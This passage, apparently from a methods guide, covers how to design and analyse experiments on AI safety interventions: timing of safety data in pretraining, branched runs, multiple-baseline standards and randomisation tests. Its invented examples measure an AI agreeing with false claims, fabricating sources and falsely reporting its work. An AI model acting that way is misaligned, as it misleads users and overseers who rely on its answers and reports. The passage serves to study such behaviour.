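The same safety text therefore seems to have less effect when it is added later, but much of this decline seems to come from its shrinking size relative to previous training rather than from the model's age. The 500 million tokens were 1% of all previous training at the first checkpoint, 0.1% at the second and about 0.01% at the third. When Lu and colleagues went back to the first checkpoint and cut the safety text to 0.1% of previous training, it still had a clear effect, but at 0.01% it had almost none.

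They also tested order directly by training two branches on the same safety text and the same web text, with the safety text last in one branch and first in the other. Averaged over three benchmarks, preference training lowered the refusal rate by 21 points when the safety text came last and 36 points when it came first. Because the amounts were equal, timing clearly mattered, specifically how recently the model had seen the safety text. In Sam and colleagues' study, the safety data always continued to the end of pretraining, so changing the starting point didn't change how recently the model had seen it.

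Later training can also shrink the effect of timing. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared inserting text about aligned AI throughout pretraining with inserting it only later. Before any post-training, late insertion changed the models' behaviour most. After post-training, the rate of misaligned answers was 13.2% with the text throughout and 15.2% with it only at the end. The end-only models were trained on an extra billion tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

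### Three branches with equal amounts of safety data

A corrected version of the study would start from ordinary web text, not filtered text. The lab would branch the run after 150, 300 and 450 billion tokens and train each branch for 50 billion tokens, including the same 5 billion tokens of safety data. It would measure the original run and each branch every 10 billion tokens, which gives at least five measurements before each branch point and five after it.

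Models follow requests poorly in the middle of pretraining, so the lab should measure each checkpoint in more than one way. It can test the raw model by giving it harmful texts to complete. It can also give a copy a short, fixed course of instruction tuning, test it, train it further on something harmless such as maths, and test it again. The lab then discards the copy, so the measurement doesn't affect the run. Lu and colleagues' results show that the last test may reveal an effect that the others miss.

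The results might look like this, with invented figures for the share of harmful requests that the model carries out:

| Start of branch (billion tokens) | Original run at the start | Original run 50 billion later | Branch 50 billion later | Effect of safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 40% | 44% | 30% | −14 points |
| 300 | 50% | 53% | 41% | −12 points |
| 450 | 57% | 59% | 49% | −10 points |

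The branches improved on their starting scores by only 10, 9 and 8 points. But the original run was getting worse over the same stretches, so the safety data had a larger effect than those figures show. As with the system-prompt rules, a sudden improvement long after a branch started would suggest another cause.

The effect shrinks from 14 points to 10, but the 5 billion tokens of safety data also fall from 3.3% of previous training at the first start to 1.1% at the third. The lab therefore shouldn't yet conclude that later checkpoints are harder to change. A fourth branch could start at 450 billion tokens and use 15 billion tokens of safety data, which restores the share to 3.3%. If its effect were close to 14 points, the smaller share would probably explain the decline.

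The learning rate is another possible reason. Developers usually lower it as training goes on, so the same safety data will move the weights less in a later branch. In the Pythia models, it fell to a tenth of its maximum. The lab should still keep the original schedule, because resetting it would introduce a second change at each start. It should also report the learning rate at all three points.

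To learn whether the effect lasts, the lab could also continue every branch on ordinary text up to 600 billion tokens and test the finished models. By then the first branch would have gone 400 billion tokens without safety data and the third only 100 billion, so the third might do best simply because its safety data was more recent. The main comparison should therefore be the one made 50 billion tokens after each start.

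### Branches of one run or separate runs

The three branches are weaker replications than three separately trained models would be, because they share the same random initial weights, the same order of data and at least 150 billion tokens of training. The second and third share 300 billion. Lu and colleagues cite Frankle and others, who found that models with a shared training path tend to reach similar solutions. If this run responds unusually well to safety data, all three branches probably will too.

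Separate runs with new random seeds don't have this problem. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Suppose the true effect varies between runs with a standard deviation of σᵣ, and estimates from branches of the same run vary around that run's effect with a standard deviation of σ_b. The standard error of the average effect is then

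three branches of one run: √(σᵣ² + σ_b²/3)

one branch from each of three runs: √((σᵣ² + σ_b²)/3)

If σᵣ is 4 points and σ_b is 3, the standard error is 4.4 points with one run and 2.9 with three. Adding branches to the single run could never bring it below 4. The lab couldn't see this problem in its own data, because the spread between three branches of one run reflects only σ_b. A standard error calculated from that spread would be about 1.7 points, when the true figure is 4.4.

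Published error bars can be too narrow for the same reason. Lu and colleagues report their main result, an advantage of 8.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.9 across three seeds. But the seeds varied only the instruction tuning, preference training and evaluation, and every branch came from the same pretraining run. Their repeat of the experiment on a Pythia model is more independent evidence. There the web branch's refusal rate fell by 25.3 points and the safety branch's by 10.5, although the two started at different rates.

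Using three branches is equivalent to treating one person three times in behavioural research. The results can show convincingly that the treatment works for that person, but another person might respond differently.

Separate runs take more compute, but the corrected design needs little enough to be repeated. The original run and its three branches take 750 billion tokens (600 + 3 × 50). Three complete copies with different seeds would take 2,250 billion, slightly less than the 2,400 billion needed to train one model for each of Sam and colleagues' four starting points. A lab that has the compute for only one copy should report an effect at three stages of a single run, not three independent replications.

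## How many tiers are enough and how to read the result

The usual minimum of three tiers is a convention. In *Single-Case Design Technical Documentation*, which set out draft standards for single-case research for the What Works Clearinghouse, Kratochwill, Hitchcock and colleagues (2010) required at least three attempts to show an effect, at three different times. They conceded there was "no formal basis" for the number, which followed the advice in textbooks and published articles, and they preferred four or more tiers.

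### What the standards require

The What Works Clearinghouse (2022) kept the three tiers in version 5.0 of its handbook but lengthened the baselines. A study needs the following for the top rating:

| | 2010 standards | 2022 handbook |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | At least three, with phase changes at three different times | The same |
| Measurements in each baseline | 5 | 6 |
| Measurements after each phase change | 5 | 5 |
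| Baseline trend | Reviewers judge it from the graph | Reviewers calculate an overlap score |

A study with only three or four measurements in some phases can still qualify for a lower rating, "with reservations". The 2022 handbook also accepts any phase with at least three identical measurements, because another would probably add nothing.

Special-education researchers in the CEC Division for Research (2019) objected even to the five-measurement minimum in an earlier version of the handbook. Each extra baseline session can delay help for a child, whereas an AI team working on a test copy only has to run another 200 prompts per behaviour. The invented example has five baseline sessions for agreement with false claims, one fewer than the 2022 handbook requires, so the team should add its first rule at session 7 or later.

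To calculate the overlap score, reviewers pair each of the last three baseline measurements with each measurement before those three, and find the share of pairs in which the later measurement is better. A score above 0.85 lowers the rating. This limit, which the handbook calls "relatively arbitrary", is intended to catch only egregious cases. But six measurements give only nine pairs, and a baseline of that length with no underlying trend would exceed the limit 10% of the time by chance. With 13 measurements, this falls to about 4%.

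The researcher must also decide when each phase change happens, so an outsider who tracks a supplier's staggered release of a safeguard could not meet the standards. When the measurements are direct observations of behaviour, a second assessor must score at least 20% of them. The two assessors must agree at least 80% of the time or reach 0.60 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. An AI team comparing two judges should use kappa, because if failures occur in 12% of replies, a judge that never flagged a failure would still agree with an accurate judge 88% of the time.

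### Reading the graph

Single-case researchers judge results mostly by visual analysis, which means looking at a graph of every session. Kratochwill and colleagues divide this into four steps. The reader first checks that the baseline is predictable, then looks for a consistent pattern within each phase, compares each phase with the one before it, and counts how many times the effect appeared at different dates.

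These comparisons use six features. The table applies them to invented rates of agreement with false claims: 41, 37, 43, 39, 42 and 38% in baseline and 14, 10, 13, 11 and 12% with the rule.

| Feature | What the reader compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Level | The average of each phase | 40%, then 12% |
| Trend | The slope of the best-fitting straight line | The baseline falls by only 0.1 points a session |
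| Variability | The spread within each phase | 37–43%, then 10–14% |
| Overlap | The share of sessions in one phase that fall within the other's range | None |
| Speed of change | The last three baseline sessions and the first three with the rule | 39.7%, then 12.3% |
| Consistency | The same phase in different tiers | Depends on the other two behaviours |

Under the 2010 standards, three demonstrations of an effect with no failures count as strong evidence. Three demonstrations with at least one failure count as moderate evidence, and fewer than three demonstrations count as no evidence. A three-tier study therefore drops from "strong" to "no evidence" if one tier fails. If an untreated tier changes when the researcher treats another, the rating can be no higher than moderate.

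Whether a tier fails can depend on who reads the graph. For *How Many Tiers Do We Need?*, Lanovaz and Turgeon asked two professors of behaviour analysis to judge 900 simulated tiers, one at a time and in random order. The professors agreed on 87% of them. Both had low false-positive rates (5% and 2%), but one detected 89% of the real effects and the other 69%. When all three tiers of a graph contained a real effect, the first professor detected all three 79% of the time and the second 40% of the time.

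Readers also disagree about how many clear changes are needed. Lanovaz and Turgeon cite an earlier study by Wolfe, Seaman and Drasgow in which 35% of raters accepted two clear changes out of three as enough.

### Is three out of three too strict?

Lanovaz and Turgeon think an effect in two out of three tiers should often be enough. They simulated 5,000 graphs with a real effect, averaging three standard deviations, and 5,000 with none. They judged each tier with the dual-criteria method, a visual aid that Swoboda, Kratochwill and Levin (2010) recommend for multiple baselines. The method extends the baseline's average and trend lines into the next phase and counts the measurements there that fall beyond both.

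| Tiers in the design | Tiers that must change | False positives | Real effects detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.7% | 80% |
| 3 | 2 | 1.7% | 89% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.1% | 54% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.2% | 82% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.5% | 92% |

In these simulations, requiring all three tiers to change misses nearly half of the real effects. Adding a fourth tier and still requiring three to change detects most of those missed effects.

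An AI team often has less need to relax it. The drops in the invented example are five to eight times the standard error of a single session, well above the simulated average of three. With effects that large, a tier that shows no clear change probably has a cause other than chance, and the team should look for it.

These simulations cover only chance variation. Slocum and colleagues point out that data analysis alone can't show whether the intervention caused a change. They think three tiers are enough if the lags are long, outside causes are unlikely, and the effects are prompt, large and consistent. More tiers may be necessary when the behaviour is sensitive to events that the researcher doesn't control, such as a supplier updating the model every few weeks.

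### Prompts, sessions and tiers

At a failure rate of 40%, a session of 200 prompts has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. With 2,000 prompts, it falls to 1.1 points. But the true rate may also vary between sessions, for example because the supplier sends requests to different servers. If that variation has a standard deviation of s, a session's measured rate varies by

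√(p(1 − p)/n + s²)

where p is the average failure rate and n is the number of prompts. If s is 4 points, the total is 5.3 points with 200 prompts and still 4.1 with 2,000. A team with 10,000 prompts to spend on a baseline would do better to run many small sessions than a few large ones. Five sessions of 2,000 prompts give an average with a standard error of 1.9 points, while 50 sessions of 200 give 0.7. To see whether it has this problem, the team can check whether its baseline sessions vary by more than the 3.5 points expected from sampling alone.

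If an update arrives at the same time as the first rule, more prompts or sessions can't show which of them caused a drop, so the team still needs further tiers. With 1,000 prompts before the change and 1,000 after, a drop from 40% to 12% is 15 standard errors whether the rule or the update caused it.

### Randomising the schedule

A team can also randomise its schedule and base a statistical test on the randomisation. Suppose the team in the original example had chosen the order of its three behaviours at random, with rules starting at sessions 6, 11 and 16. If the rules do nothing, the rates would have been the same under any order. The team can therefore treat each of the six possible orders as the real one and use the actual data to calculate the average drop from the five sessions before each start to the five sessions after it.

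| Start for agreement | Start for fabricated sources | Start for false reports | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (actual) | 11 (actual) | 16 (actual) | 21.7 points |
| 6 | 16 | 11 | 9.3 |
| 16 | 11 | 6 | 6.7 |
| 11 | 6 | 16 | 5.7 |
| 11 | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| 16 | 6 | 11 | 0 |

The p-value is the share of schedules that give a drop at least as large as the actual schedule's. Here only the actual schedule does, so the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. Researchers usually require 0.05 or less, so a three-tier design can't produce a significant result by this method, even with perfect data.

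In 1986 Wampold and Worsham proposed randomising the order of the tiers. N tiers have N! possible orders, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/24 (0.042) for four tiers and 1/120 (0.008) for five. In 1998 Koehler and Levin also randomised each tier's start, choosing it from a short list of sessions. If each of three tiers has three possible starts, there are 3! × 3 × 3 × 3 = 162 arrangements, and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.006. If a team allows only two of the six orders to limit cross-effects, 54 arrangements remain, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.019.

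*Remote delivery of culturally adapted prevent-teach-reinforce* (2026) drew its schedules this way for two groups of three families with young autistic children. The first family in each group could start at session 6 or 7, the second at 8 or 9, and the third at 10 or 11. This gives 48 possible arrangements per group, but phase changes can fall only one session apart, so one event could easily affect two families at once. An AI team can avoid this by leaving several sessions between one tier's possible start points and the next tier's.

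*A Randomized Case Series Approach to Testing Efficacy of Interventions* explains that researchers can use the test only if they drew the schedule at random from a set of permissible ones. Unlike Christ's calculation, the test doesn't assume that outside events fall at random, because the team's dates are random. It also works when neighbouring sessions resemble each other. Levin (2026), in *Single-Case Intervention Research in the Health Sciences*, warns that ordinary tests such as the t-test find too many effects in such data.

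In simulations with 60 measurements per participant and a 5% limit on false positives, *Power of a randomization test in a single case multiple baseline AB design* found an actual false-positive rate of 4.6% with three participants. The rate was only 1% with two participants, which makes the test too conservative to detect much.

Randomisation can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of anything that always accompanies them, such as a server restart, because the restarts follow the same random schedule.

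### Choosing dates after seeing the data

Researchers who wait for one tier to improve before treating the next may bias the timing through their own judgement, so Levin recommends choosing the start points at random.

AI teams are especially likely to act when things look bad. Suppose a server fault raises the rate of fabricated sources from 30% to 45% for a week. Users complain, the team adds a rule, and the supplier fixes the fault the next day. The rate falls by 15 points even if the rule does nothing. If this happens with each of three behaviours, the team sees three drops just after adding its rules, because it added each rule in response to a temporary rise. Drawing the intervention dates before the first session prevents bad results from influencing when the team intervenes.

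With fixed dates, a baseline may be unsteady when the intervention is due. One compromise is to have someone judge steadiness without knowing which behaviour will get the intervention next. The 2022 handbook accepts such "masked" designs as well as randomised ones.

The team must also decide in advance how soon it expects an effect. If it can decide after seeing the results that a rule "took two sessions to work", it can make a chance drop look like a success. Similarly, a team that picked the best-fitting of all 162 arrangements and then called it the planned schedule would get a p-value of 1/162 whether or not its rules worked.

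When the team expects a gradual effect, as with a rule about what an agent writes in its memory, it can specify the expected curve. *Testing delayed, gradual, and temporary treatment effects in randomized single-case experiments* measures how closely the data correlate with such a curve and repeats the calculation for every permissible start point. Its example is a study by te Brake and colleagues in which seven recreational runners used a beat to increase their steps per minute.

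### A decision rule for the invented example

The following plan extends the example to 27 sessions. The team randomly orders the three behaviours, then draws the first start from sessions 7 to 9, the second from 14 to 16, and the third from 21 to 23. This leaves at least five sessions between phase changes and at least five after the last one. The team also measures disclosure of personal details, which occurs at a rate of about 20%, as a control tier.

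| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Steady baseline | The three sessions before the rule average within 7 points of the three before those |
| Size | The first five sessions with the rule average at least 10 points below the five before it |
| Delay | Each of the first two sessions with the rule is below every baseline session |
| Untreated behaviours | At each phase change, no untreated five-session average moves by more than 5 points in either direction |
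| Randomisation test | The p-value across the 162 arrangements is 0.05 or less |

A behaviour passes if it meets the first three criteria. The team will claim that rules of this form work if all three behaviours pass and the results meet the last two criteria. If only two behaviours pass, or an untreated behaviour moves too far, the team will call the result mixed and investigate before claiming anything. Any other result counts as a failure.

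The tolerances are based on sampling error. Chance alone would push at least one untreated behaviour past the 5-point tolerance in about 5% of experiments. If the baseline sessions in a pilot vary more than sampling error predicts, the team should widen the tolerances before the experiment starts. The 10-point minimum is a practical choice, since a smaller reduction may not justify adding another rule to the prompt.

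Moving a single date by hand would undo the randomisation. Researchers can instead specify in the plan that all remaining rules will start five sessions later than drawn if the supplier announces an update.

### A clear result and an ambiguous one

Suppose that, under the draw, the rule on agreement starts at session 8, the rule on fabricated sources at session 14 and the rule on false reports at session 22. The table shows two possible outcomes, which differ only in the last behaviour.

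| | Agreement | Fabricated sources | False reports, clear result | False reports, ambiguous result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five sessions before the rule | 40% | 30% | 25% | 18% |
| Lowest baseline session | 36% | 25% | 19% | 14% |
| First two sessions with the rule | 13%, 11% | 9%, 12% | 9%, 7% | 12%, 10% |
| First five sessions with the rule | 12% | 10% | 8% | 11% |
| Drop | 28 points | 20 points | 17 points | 7 points |

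In the clear result, the baselines are steady and no untreated behaviour moves by more than 3 points at any phase change. None of the other 161 arrangements gives as large an average drop, so the p-value is 0.006. All three behaviours pass, and the team can make its claim.

In the ambiguous result, false reports fall from 25% to 18% at session 14, when the team adds the rule on fabricated sources. This 7-point fall exceeds the tolerance. At session 22, the rule on false reports lowers them by another 7 points. This second drop is prompt and too large to be chance, but it is below the 10-point minimum. The result is therefore mixed.

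Without a written rule, the team might have compared the original 25% with the final 11% and reported a 14-percentage-point drop as a success. The randomisation test would still have given a low p-value, because the first two drops are so large. If only one other arrangement gave a larger average drop than the actual one, the p-value would be 2/162, or 0.012.

Published advice differs on how to read this result. Under the 2010 standards, it would count as no evidence, because only two behaviours changed as required. Under Lanovaz and Turgeon's criterion, two clear changes out of three would be enough. But a model update at session 14 could have lowered fabricated sources as well as false reports, in which case only the drop in agreement would be convincing.

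Suppose a withdrawal test on a copy shows that the rule on fabricated sources caused both drops at session 14. The rule on false reports would still have missed the 10-point minimum, although it removed more than a third of the remaining failures. The team might reasonably choose a percentage reduction as the criterion for its next experiment, but it can't change the criterion for this one.
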